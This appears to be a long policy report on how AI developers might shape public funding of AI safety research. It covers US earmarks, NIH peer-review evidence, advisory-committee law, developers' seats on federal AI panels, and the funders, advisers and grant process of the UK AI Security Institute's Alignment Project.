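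A later study of city and county governments, described in the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise's *The Returns to Lobbying*, reached a similar result by a different method. It used the housing crash of the late 2000s, which threatened local tax revenue and led some governments to lobby more. Those governments received about $5 in earmarks for each extra dollar they spent on lobbying. The agreement with the published university study is encouraging because the two studies relied on factors that have little in common, house prices and overhead rates.

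Neither study shows what a frontier developer would get for its money. Companies can use campaign donations as well as lobbyists, and they usually want policy changes that are hard to value. Both studies also use data from before the current limits on earmarks. De Figueiredo and Silverman estimated what universities gained, not what the public lost. If one university's earmark replaces another's grant, the harm depends on which university would have done better research.

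### Is earmarked research worse?

Supporters of earmarks say that peer review, in which scientists judge one another's proposals, concentrates money in a few elite universities whose staff sit on the panels, and favours safe projects over unusual ones. John Silber, then president of Boston University, made this case to Congress in 1987. His university had an interest in the matter and later reported the highest lobbying spending in de Figueiredo and Silverman's data, $760,000 in one year. The claim that earmarks spread money more widely has some truth, since each top-ranked department lowered a university's expected earmark by about $50,000. But earmarks favour universities with a legislator on the right committee, so a university that review panels overlook is not much better off under them.

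Another argument is that earmarks pay for the buildings and equipment a university needs before it can compete for grants. The economist Abigail Payne discusses this argument in *Do US Congressional earmarks increase research output at universities?* According to Krueger's summary, her research suggested that earmarks may increase the number of papers a university publishes but reduce their quality, measured by citations.

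Holmer Kok, Dries Faems and Pedro de Faria (2022) compared earmarked and competitive projects more directly by examining 321 research projects in the Energy Department's Hydrogen Program, which funded both kinds until 2011. Peer reviewers gave the earmarked projects considerably lower scores. But the Stockholm School of Economics' *Are politically-selected research and development projects always inferior?* reports that those projects did not consistently do worse on publications and patents. Further tests suggested that the reviewers may have been biased against earmarked work.

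The result weakens the assumption that political selection always produces worse research, but it doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. Legislators did not choose projects at random, and "not consistently worse" means that earmarked projects may still have done worse on some measures. Patents and papers would also be poor measures of safety research. A university could publish many papers on testing AI models without checking a developer's most important safety claim, and an earmark tailored to its existing work would not require that check.

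### Suspension, return and the current rules

Earmarks kept growing for most of the 2000s. The Chronicle of Higher Education counted more than 2,300 projects at 920 institutions in fiscal 2008, worth at least $2.25 billion. Congress banned earmarks in 2011 after years of complaints about waste and favouritism. fedbudgetguy's *Congressionally Directed Spending (Earmarks) Explained* explains that the ban rested on party rules and committee practice, not a statute. Congress could therefore end it without passing a law.

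Congress brought earmarks back in 2021, when the House Appropriations Committee invited requests for fiscal 2022. Nearly 5,000 projects received more than $9.6 billion for that fiscal year, according to Schabes, writing for SSTI, an organisation that follows technology-based economic development. The Government Accountability Office puts the total for fiscal 2022 to 2024 at about $39 billion.

The new rules address some of the old complaints. House members must post every request on their official websites, with the proposed recipient's name and address, according to the *FY2027 Community Project Funding Resource Guide* from Rep. Evans's office. Members and their families cannot have a financial interest in a request, and for-profit organisations cannot receive the money, according to another member's *FY27 Community Project Funding Resource Guide* (2026). The House limits its earmarks to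 half of one percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, according to the *Community Project Funding Guidance* from Rep. Sylvia Garcia's office. The other member's guide prints the limit as .05%, which must be a slip, because the nearly $8 billion of earmarks in the House's fiscal 2026 bills would then imply $16 trillion of discretionary spending, far more than the whole federal budget.

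For fiscal 2022, both chambers limited earmarks to 1% of discretionary spending and banned direct awards to for-profit entities, and GAO reports similar rules for the next two years. The campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste still lists the for-profit ban among the rules in its *2026 Congressional Pig Book* (2026), along with a declaration about members' financial interests. It says senators can make any number of requests and House members can make 15, though the House guides put the limit at 20. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY 2026 Congressionally Directed Spending* page lists senators' requests and the projects that received money.

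The House has also narrowed what some earmarks can fund. Its fiscal 2027 guidance limits earmarks in the health, labour and education bill to building work, equipment and similar costs at facilities for health care, health training or medical research, according to Feldesman's *New House Guidance Changes Community Project Funding (Earmark) Eligibility* (2026). A university seeking an earmark for a general AI safety laboratory would have to request it through another bill.

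Members of the Appropriations Committee still have an advantage in securing earmarks, despite publicity. Roll Call's *Republicans, appropriators dominate House earmarks* (2025) found that they led the totals in the House's fiscal 2026 bills.

### AI projects in the 2026 spending law

The Congressional Record (2026) for 6 January lists the earmarks in the bill that funds the Commerce Department and others. Many go through the research account of NIST, the standards agency named in ARI's tax plan. Among the NIST projects whose House sponsors run alphabetically from Adams to Meng, 12 mention AI in their titles, and these total about $15.3 million.

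| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | House sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas State University System | AI and data science for steelmaking | $2,100,000 | Crawford (R) |
| University of South Florida | AI and cyber workshop equipment | $2,000,000 | Lee (R) |
| City of Hope | Generative AI for cancer detection | $1,980,000 | Jack (R) |
| University of Maryland | Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,031,000 | Ivey (D) |
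| Virginia State University | Generative AI and industrial cybersecurity | $1,031,000 | McClellan (D) |
| Palm Beach State College | AI cybersecurity research and training | $1,031,000 | Frankel (D) |
| Rockhurst University | Cybersecurity and AI programmes | $1,031,000 | Cleaver (D) |
| California State University, San Bernardino | AI and virtual reality research and retraining | $1,031,000 | Aguilar (D) |
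| Hope Through Housing Foundation | AI innovation lab | $1,031,000 | Aguilar (D) |
| St. Mary's University, San Antonio | Instruments for AI and other fields | $1,031,000 | Castro (D) |
| University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston | Computing for AI and biomedical research | $1,031,000 | Green (D) |
| San Diego State University Research Foundation | AI-enabled robotics training | $1,000,000 | Jacobs (D) |

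None of the 12 project titles mentions AI safety, though the two cybersecurity centres or Maryland's AI centre could do some work on it. Most of the projects use AI in another field or train people to work with it. The three with Republican sponsors received about $2 million each, and the nine with Democratic sponsors received about $1 million each. This suggests that control of the House affected the amounts more than the research did.

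No frontier developer appears in these 12 entries. However, the table lists only the recipient, purpose, place, amount and sponsors, so it would not show whether a university planned to buy a developer's services or whether a developer had encouraged the request. For fiscal 2027, POPVOX's *Community Project Funding* tracks House requests and the projects in House bills, but it warns that neither a request nor inclusion in a bill amounts to an award.

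### What a developer could still do

The for-profit ban applies only to the recipient of an earmark, so a university can still use the money to pay companies. If a university won $1,031,000 for an AI testing centre and spent $300,000 of it on computing and access to commercial models, some of the public money would end up with a developer. The sum would matter little to a large developer, since the whole earmark equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

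A developer would gain more from shaping the centre's work. It could offer the university free access to its models, help write the application and suggest which faults the centre should study. The House funds projects one year at a time, so the centre might come to depend on the developer's support between earmarks. Tests that the developer had helped design could then appear to come from an independent public laboratory. The arrangement could also benefit small universities, which may struggle to get access to models any other way.

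Developers could also support a request more openly. The House wants evidence that a project has local backing, and Rep. Evans's office accepts council resolutions, public planning documents and "other compelling evidence of community support". A company with a data centre in the district could write a letter praising the university's plan. De Figueiredo and Silverman's results suggest the company should choose a district whose representative sits on the Appropriations Committee, though they did not test whether a company's support helps a university.

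A developer can gain much more from the budget for a whole programme than from an earmark. The National Law Review's *House of Representatives Kicks Off the Fiscal Year 2027 Appropriations Cycle* (2026) lists three kinds of request that House members can make: earmarks, more or less money for an existing programme, and written instructions to the agency that runs it. The for-profit ban does not apply to the programme, so a developer could lobby for another $50 million for AI testing and then compete for some of the contracts. Anthropic's lobbying on the Genesis Mission concerned a budget of this kind.

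Such a request can also favour one company without naming it, if the description of the work fits only that company's product. Fedbudgetguy lists a February 2026 report by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense on what the group calls "backdoor earmarks" in the Pentagon budget. The Senate committee's page has no list of earmarks for the defence part of the 2026 spending laws, so anyone looking for such favours there would have to read the programme descriptions and work out which suppliers fit them.

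A developer might also want a programme to stay small. If NIST planned to check companies' published safety claims, for example, the developer's lobbyist could ask legislators not to fund the checks. Earmark lists would not record that request because they include only requests for funding.

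## Expert panels and research priorities in US public funding

Spending laws do not name the recipients of most federal research grants. Scientists review the proposals, and an agency funds those they rate best. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs the largest system of this kind, and economists have used its records to look for outside influence. Nobody has done the same for AI safety grants, so the evidence here comes from medicine and applies by analogy.

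### How a topic gets ahead of the reviewers

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes how NIH chooses which grant applications to fund. Staff send each application to a study section, a committee of 15 to 30 scientists who serve four-year terms, joined by 10 to 20 temporary members. Up to three members score each application first, and a third to a half of applications go no further. The whole committee discusses the rest and votes anonymously. The NIH institute responsible for the field then funds applications in order of average score until its money runs out, departing from that order in fewer than 4% of cases.

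Legislators have little chance of changing a score, but they can influence which subjects get money. In the reports that accompany spending bills, they often "urge" or "encourage" an agency to support certain research. This guidance has no legal force, but agencies follow it because the legislators who write it also set their next budget. The economist Deepak Hegde told The Wall Street Journal that NIH has to pay attention to what appropriators want (excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014).

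*Political influence behind the veil of peer review* (Hegde, 2008) examined 20 years of these reports and found only two that steered NIH money to a named institution, as an earmark would. Requests to support particular subjects were much more common, and reports singled out up to 30 research fields for a single large institute. In the report for fiscal 1996, for example, a House subcommittee urged the alcohol institute to support research on moderate drinking, including its effects on the heart. The University of California at San Francisco received a grant on that subject in 1996, around the time that Nancy Pelosi, who represented the city, joined the subcommittee. Hegde accepts that such coincidences don't prove a connection.

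Guidance can change which proposals win even if every reviewer is fair. In the earlier example, an agency spends $10 million on the 20 best AI safety proposals. If a committee report recommends more work on automated testing and the agency reserves $3 million for it, the open competition can fund only 14 projects. An automated testing proposal ranked 35th overall could then win a grant, while a plan to check developers' published safety claims, ranked 17th, gets nothing.

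### Did legislators' home states get more?

Hegde tested whether NIH money followed the legislators who controlled its budget. He used grants to 8,310 universities, hospitals, companies and other institutions from 1984 to 2003, and counted how many members of the relevant House and Senate subcommittees came from each institution's state. In simplified form, his model is:

log(grants) = *β* × (subcommittee members from the state) + common trend + institution's own constant

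The constant accounts for lasting differences between institutions, such as size and quality, so *β* measures how an institution's funding changed when its state gained or lost a member. Each House subcommittee member was associated with 5.9% more funding, worth about $370,000 to the average institution over a two-year Congress. For 2003, Hegde attributes $0.9 billion of the $20 billion in peer-reviewed grants to this effect. He found no similar effect for Senate subcommittee members.

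The gains went mainly to state universities (8.8% per member) and small businesses (10.3%). The estimate for the 175 larger companies in the data was negative but much too imprecise to be informative, so the study does not directly show what a company like Google could gain.

Hegde also examined departures from the subcommittee. Funding rose by about 6% while a state had a member and returned to its earlier level after the member left, as would be expected if members influenced funding. Falling grants are unlikely to have caused the departures, since six of the nine were due to death or retirement from public life. But nine departures is a small sample. The estimated increase is also oddly uneven, at 0.1% for states with one House member and 10.9% for states with two, though both figures are imprecise.

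Hannum (2016), *A Replication of “Political Influence behind the Veil of Peer Review”*, re-examined the data and concluded that they do not support the finding. Hegde, the original author, responded in *Reply to “A Replication of ‘Political Influence Behind the Veil’”* (2016), accusing Hannum of committing "exactly the wrong that replication exercises are meant to right". The 5.9% is therefore better treated as a disputed estimate than as an established one.

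Hegde is careful about whether the influence did harm, and he did not estimate the loss to science. If research should be funded according to scientific promise and the burden of disease, any other influence wastes money. Legislators might still improve matters if they know something about public needs that NIH does not. He doubts that this explains his results, because the extra money went to institutions in members' own states, in fields where those institutions were relatively weak. Institutions in the bottom two quarters of a field gained 3.6% and 6.4% per member, while the strong ones gained nothing measurable. Somebody who wants research spread more evenly around the country might count that as a benefit.

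### Patient groups and "soft earmarks"

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015), by Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, measures lobbying, which Hegde's first study did not. It covers 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. For each disease, they matched patient groups' lobbying spending with the number of "soft earmarks", their term for statements in congressional reports urging NIH to study the disease, and then with the grants NIH awarded.

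In the statistical appendix to *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat compare each disease with itself over time and account for deaths, scientific publications and earlier grants. Among groups already spending substantial sums, doubling lobbying spending was associated with about 0.17 more soft earmarks the next year, or roughly one extra earmark for every six diseases. Soft earmarks were in turn associated with more NIH money. Once the researchers had accounted for the earmarks, lobbying had no visible separate effect on grants, so patient groups seem to have worked through Congress rather than by persuading NIH directly.

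The extra money appeared in grants that NIH had solicited by announcing an interest in a subject. For proposals based on scientists' own ideas, the estimated effect was less than a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with guidance changing the calls for proposals but not how proposals are scored. However, if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is about 1.6 times its standard error, a little below the usual significance threshold of 2.

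NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates the overall effect of lobbying at 3% to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Solicited grants make up less than a third of all NIH grants, but in the study they were about twice as large as other grants on average.

Hegde and Sampat worry less about this influence than Hegde did about home-state favouritism. Patient groups lobbied more as deaths rose, and their lobbying was more likely to be associated with a change in funding where scientific opportunities were better. Hegde and Sampat therefore think that Congress may have learned something useful from the lobbying, and that lobbying does not necessarily distort public science.

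That defence would apply only partly to AI developers. A patient group and the public both want a cure, but a developer may not want research that exposes its products' faults. Congress can also check a patient group's case against death counts, while there is no comparable number for the danger from an AI model.

Lobbies can also affect the measures that policymakers use. *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, which examines 53 diseases over 19 years, finds that advocacy groups changed how money was distributed and promoted standard measures for comparing diseases. Once officials compare diseases by research dollars per death, for example, those that kill have an advantage over those that disable. An AI developer that persuaded officials to judge safety programmes by benchmark scores might gain a similar advantage that lasts much longer than one budget year.

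### Why keep reviewers who have a stake?

Excluding anyone close to the work under review would be the simplest protection against bias, but Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that this would probably make NIH's funding choices slightly worse.

In a 2013 draft, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would not separate favouritism from quality. Li instead compared applicants who were considered at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were regular members. Regular members have more influence on the committee than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications.

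Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Scientists applying for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research, so they tend to publish it whether or not they get the grant. She matched the titles of applications with papers that appeared soon afterwards and used the papers' citations to measure quality.

In Li's draft, each additional regular member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Those reviewers were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their own area. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. Li's published article describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak.

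Li's model shows when a committee should follow advice from a reviewer who has a stake in the decision. Let *U* be the value of the next best use of the money and *B* the reviewer's private benefit from seeing a project funded. A neutral reviewer recommends a project if its expected quality is above *U*, while a reviewer with a stake recommends it if its expected quality is above *U* − *B*. If *U* is 10 and *B* is 2, the committee will fund some projects worth only 8 or 9, but it may still do well by following the advice. If *B* is 9, the reviewer recommends nearly everything, so the committee learns too little from the recommendation and should ignore it.

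For a scientist, *B* might be the satisfaction of seeing a favourite subject get more attention. An AI developer's employee could have far more at stake, and *B* could be negative if the proposal were to look for faults in the employer's models. Li's estimate comes from scientists judging other scientists, and the case for keeping interested experts on a panel weakens as their stake grows.

Other evidence supports expert review. *Does peer review choose the best science?* reports that, among about 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, those with better review scores produced better research. But it could not follow proposals that NIH turned down, and citations are an imperfect measure in both studies, because an established group of scientists may over-cite its own members as well as over-fund them. Li also warns that a clubby system can deter newcomers from entering a field at all.

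In an experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, reviewers scored medical research proposals more harshly when the proposals were closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also cites this result. The review was blinded, so the favouritism Li found may have been towards people whose names the reviewers knew, rather than towards subjects.

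### The law on outside advisers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs committees that the President or a federal agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. It covers NIH's study sections and would cover a panel of AI researchers that an agency created to recommend safety priorities.

The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and tells agencies to prevent any special interest from influencing the committee inappropriately. It sets no quotas, so an agency could appoint six employees of AI developers and two academics to a panel on AI testing and argue that the panel needed technical knowledge. Some courts have declined to review such choices because the statute gives them no clear standard to apply.

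Committees must normally announce their meetings, admit the public and release their papers. Agencies can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or personal information, and NIH closes study section meetings for these reasons. The public can therefore attend discussions of which subjects deserve money, but not the meetings where reviewers decide who gets it.

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on a panel member's legal status. Someone appointed for personal expertise usually becomes a "special government employee", who must disclose financial interests and stay out of matters that would affect them. A "representative" speaks for an outside group, such as an industry, and is exempt from the main conflict-of-interest statute. This exemption makes sense if everyone knows that the member is there to argue a case, but it works badly if the agency then treats the member's view as neutral expertise.

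Even special government employees can be exempt from the restrictions. An official can waive them in writing if the government's need for a member outweighs the potential conflict, and a standing exemption lets committee members advise on general matters that affect their employer only as part of a wider class.

If a Google engineer sat on a panel as a special government employee, the exemption would probably let the engineer recommend spending more on automated testing and less on independent checks of safety claims, because this would affect all developers. But the engineer would need a waiver to judge a grant application in which Google was a partner. The law is stricter about individual awards than about research priorities, even though a change in priorities can affect many awards.

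The Act also has gaps. A subcommittee that reports to a full committee, rather than to the agency, does not have to meet in public. The full committee is supposed to discuss the subcommittee's work before adopting it, but by then the subcommittee may have settled the options and the wording. An agency can hire a contractor to assemble experts, and courts have held that such a panel can fall outside the Act if the agency does not control it. The Act does not apply when an official asks ten executives for their individual opinions without seeking a group recommendation.

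### Developers' seats on AI panels

Executives of frontier developers have sat on several federal AI bodies, none of which awarded safety grants.

| Body | Developers taking part | Role | Power over safety research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security AI board, 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft | Advice on AI in critical infrastructure | None |
| President's science council, 2026 | Meta | Advice to the President | Can recommend priorities |
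| AI safety consortium at NIST, 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others | Work on tests and guidance | No grants, but could affect what funders measure |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Advice on the national AI programme | Can comment on the balance of funding |

The Department of Homeland Security's board had the most famous members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also served on it. The department created the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In November 2024 the department published a framework it had developed with the board, recommending voluntary practices for developers, infrastructure operators and others. Two months later, the new administration dismissed the members of the department's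 advisory committees. The board may have helped make the framework gentler on developers, but it had no research budget to influence.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has a broader remit. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) says the council advises the President on strengthening American leadership in science and technology, which could include research spending. President Trump named its first members in March 2026, according to The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). They include the heads of Meta and Nvidia. If the council recommended more money for AI safety research, the White House could include it in a budget request. Congress would then have to approve the money, and an agency would have to write the call for proposals. Council members could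 argue for their priorities at the start of this process but would control none of the later steps.

More than 200 organisations joined the NIST consortium when it began in 2024, including universities and civil society groups as well as the main developers. Members sign research agreements under which a federal laboratory can share staff and equipment but cannot pay its partners. They have no vote on grants, but they could influence funding through their technical work, because a testing method that NIST adopts could later appear in another agency's call for proposals or help define eligible research under a tax credit like ARI's. With so many members, though, no single developer could easily dictate the method.

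Congress gave the National AI Advisory Committee the role closest to steering research money by making it responsible for advising on the balance of activities and funding across the federal AI programme. James Manyika, a Google executive, was its first vice-chair. Agencies could ignore that advice, and the committee covered workforce, competitiveness and many other subjects besides safety.

Showing that a seat on one of these bodies had an effect would require evidence that a developer's representative pushed for a recommendation, that an agency changed its safety funding in response, and that the agency would not have done so anyway. No such case appears to be on the public record as of December 2026. The evidence from NIH suggests looking for influence first in calls for proposals and congressional reports, where developers may have no formal seat.

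### Access without a committee

An executive can influence policy without going through a committee. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces a pledge that the White House announced in September 2026 to the influence of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to a single unnamed source, Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. The pledge was not a research programme, but the episode suggests that Zuckerberg's access to the President mattered more than his place on the science council. Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*, reports that the administration cancelled a meeting of the council in early November.

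Personal access could now matter more for grants as well. An executive order of August 2025 requires agencies to have senior political appointees review calls for proposals and individual awards. Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant* quotes its instruction that appointees must use their own judgement and not "routinely defer to the recommendations of others". The argument for the order is that reviewers had approved work the administration considers dangerous or ideological, and that elected leaders should answer for how agencies spend public money. Critics see the order as an attack on peer review. *The Quiet Attack On Science*, by 27 UNIHTED, argues that a federal grants regulation proposed in 2026 would go further towards replacing scientific review with political decisions.

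Neither the order nor the proposed regulation gives developers a formal role, but a company that wanted to change a call for AI safety proposals or stop an award would need to persuade one appointee instead of a committee of scientists. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would not require anyone to announce the conversation or keep minutes.

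## The UK Alignment Project: developers as co-funders of public grants

Some of the developers that sit on US advisory bodies have no safety grants to award in that role but help pay for such grants in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the government's science and technology department, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. It supports outside research on alignment and on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, back the fund.

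### Who paid

The UK government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Anthropic and AWS were among the first backers, along with Canadian research bodies, charities, private investors and two British public research funders. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government also invited other companies to join.

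Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the fund with the technical alignment and oversight projects that Open Philanthropy supported in 2024, worth about $12 million, and with a separate £59 million programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British public agency that also backs the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy is the largest charitable funder in the field and the main funder of Transformer.

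Researchers asked for far more money than the fund had. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, appealed for donors on social media. Irving (2025) wrote that about 100 applications were very promising but that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined the project in February 2026, when the government announced the first 60 grants and said total funding had grown to more than £27 million (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million added after the launch.

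Industry's full share is larger, but the announcements give no amounts for Anthropic or Microsoft. They also don't specify whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits. If it does, and AWS provides the full £5 million, OpenAI and AWS alone supply £10.6 million, or 39%.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants first sent a short proposal, with no more than 500 words on the problem and how they would tackle it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria that each proposal had to meet: relevance to the fund's aims, feasibility, innovation, "actionability", and a team and budget likely to deliver.

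Actionability is the criterion most open to industry's interests. Applicants were supposed to explain how others could use their results, and to consider how the research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". This is reasonable, because a safety technique that no developer can use will not make any model safer. Since the wording is "industry or regulatory", a team that wanted to check developers' published safety claims could argue that regulators needed the work, even if no developer did.

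The institute's own researchers, whom it calls research sponsors, reviewed the short proposals and shortlisted 101, rejecting about seven of every eight before any outside panel saw them. Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor, who advised on the method, risks and budget.

A panel assessed the full applications, and the institute kept sponsors off it because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. A selection board then made the final decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* attributes the same stage to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", presumably the same bodies under different names. None of these three documents names the members, so applicants could not use them to check whether a panellist worked for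 a developer.

### What "their own criteria" could mean

UK AISI also says in its guidance that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The guidance does not list those criteria or explain how much weight a funder's score carries against the panel's.

The sentence makes more sense given that the Alignment Project has several funders with different terms. According to the clarification document, each grant agreement is between the research institution and "the funder(s)". Projects that the institute paid for directly were meant to last four to six months, while others could last up to two years. Only some funders accepted applications from companies. Companies might receive venture capital instead of a grant, and an investor buying a stake in a start-up will want to know more than whether its research is innovative. But the rule applies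 to every funder, including a developer paying for research into its own products' weaknesses.

Suppose a fund has £20 million, including £4 million from a developer, and every project costs £500,000. If all the funders follow the panel's ranking, the fund pays for the top 40 projects. If the developer instead picks the eight projects its money pays for, and all eight are in the top 32, the same 40 are funded, because the other funders can spend the money they save on the projects ranked 33rd to 40th.

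The developer has more influence over projects ranked near the cut-off. If a plan to check the developer's published safety claims ranks 10th, the other funders will pay for it anyway. If the plan ranks 35th, the developer can keep it out by funding the other projects ranked 33rd to 41st. The developer can therefore decide some close cases without anyone overruling the panel, though it cannot control the whole programme.

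OpenAI denies having used any such power. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says its funding does not create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of already-vetted projects the fund can support. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

The timing supports OpenAI's statement. Applications closed in September 2025, the institute had identified promising applications by November, and the public announcement of OpenAI's money came in February. OpenAI could hardly have affected the criteria or the shortlist as a funder unless it was involved much earlier than anyone has disclosed. It could still have chosen among vetted projects, although that would be hard to reconcile with its statement. The statement also covers only OpenAI's money in that round, and Anthropic and AWS had backed the fund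 from the start.

### Publication, patents and eligibility

Researchers asked UK AISI whether funders could stop them from publishing. It replied that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on who was paying and what the project involved. Standard grant rules would generally apply, but projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. It advised applicants to "clarify any requirements with the funder before disseminating results".

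A university team that finds a way to make a developer's model help with a cyberattack should probably give the developer time to fix the flaw before publishing the method. But a funder that could postpone the paper indefinitely would have much more power. The institute did not publish a maximum delay, and researchers would see the exact terms only in the funding agreement, which was "typically not negotiable".

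Grantees own any intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If the project sub-licensed a patented safety method to its backers, a developer among them could use the method without paying, while its competitors might have to negotiate with the university. The clarification document does not specify who may receive a sub-licence. Sub-licensing would matter little for work that researchers publish openly.

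Frontier developers are unlikely to take much of the public money themselves. UK subsidy rules can exclude a business that has received more than £315,000 of this kind of aid over three years. The institute also bars grantees from spending the money on lobbying. Developers would instead benefit from the research the fund supports and the goodwill they earn by contributing.

### Advisers with two roles

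The fund has seven expert advisers. Two of them have held posts at frontier developers while advising it.

| Adviser | Main post | Tie relevant to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | OpenAI board member at the July 2025 launch |
| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | Researcher at a developer that is not a listed funder |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Founder of LawZero, which won a grant |
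| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | Runs a safety research non-profit |
| Shafi Goldwasser | University of California, Berkeley | None listed |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | None listed |
| Marcelo Mattar | New York University | None listed |

Kolter's tie to OpenAI is the most important tie to a developer, because OpenAI later became a funder. Transformer mentioned his OpenAI role when the fund launched, but both government press releases list only his university post. The February announcement includes OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution and Kolter's role as an adviser to the fund, but not the connection between the two. The press releases do list Levine's post at Google DeepMind, which UK AISI describes on the fund's website as a visiting position.

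According to the website, the advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. That would give them more influence over priorities than over individual awards, and the published selection process has no step at which they choose grants. There is also a reasonable case for having both advisers. Kolter runs a leading university machine learning department, and Li's argument for keeping knowledgeable reviewers applies to him too, though it is weaker for a company director, who has a legal duty to the company.

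The clearest overlap between an adviser and an award involves Bengio, who works independently of the frontier developers. LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won a grant to develop an AI system that checks hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio is one of the world's most cited computer scientists, so the project may well have won on merit. Nothing suggests that he took part in the decision, but conflict-of-interest rules are meant to cover awards to an adviser's own organisation.

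The published rules on conflicts of interest lack detail. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts from the first review onwards "to ensure fair assessment". It did not define a conflict or say whether a reviewer who had one must leave the room, abstain or just declare it. US law would require a comparable federal advisory panel to have a fair balance of views, but the fund's application documents contain no such requirement.

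### Who chose the questions

UK AISI wrote the research priorities, which concern how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to build systems that do not attempt them. Independent checks of developers' safety claims do not clearly fit either problem, though the institute was open to other ideas and accepted policy research as well as technical work.

UK AISI introduced the priorities on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. It said that it deliberately chose areas it thought safety researchers underrated, and that it gave more detail on some areas, such as debate, because its own teams or collaborators had worked on them. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge who knows less than they do. Irving proposed debate in 2018 while at OpenAI, in a paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

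This history shows how a developer's way of thinking could reach a public funder without any lobbying. It doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the priorities, since a scientist can take an idea to a new employer because it is good. The institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

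In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute, Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks companies' access to powerful models, their culture and some groupthink keep their safety work within a fairly narrow range.

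### What sponsorship does to research elsewhere

Research on medicine and public health suggests that company money is strongly associated with the questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tended to support work on products and activities that companies could sell. Another seven used internal company documents, which showed companies promoting research topics that supported their legal and political positions.

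Sponsorship is also associated with more favourable findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of drug and medical device studies by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, found that studies with company sponsors were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that second rate, if 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

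The second result is harder to apply to the Alignment Project. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, choose the treatment to compare with their own and control the data. In the Alignment Project, academics propose the projects and the institute oversees them. Many of the projects are also mathematical, and OpenAI's funding does not make a proof more likely to be correct.

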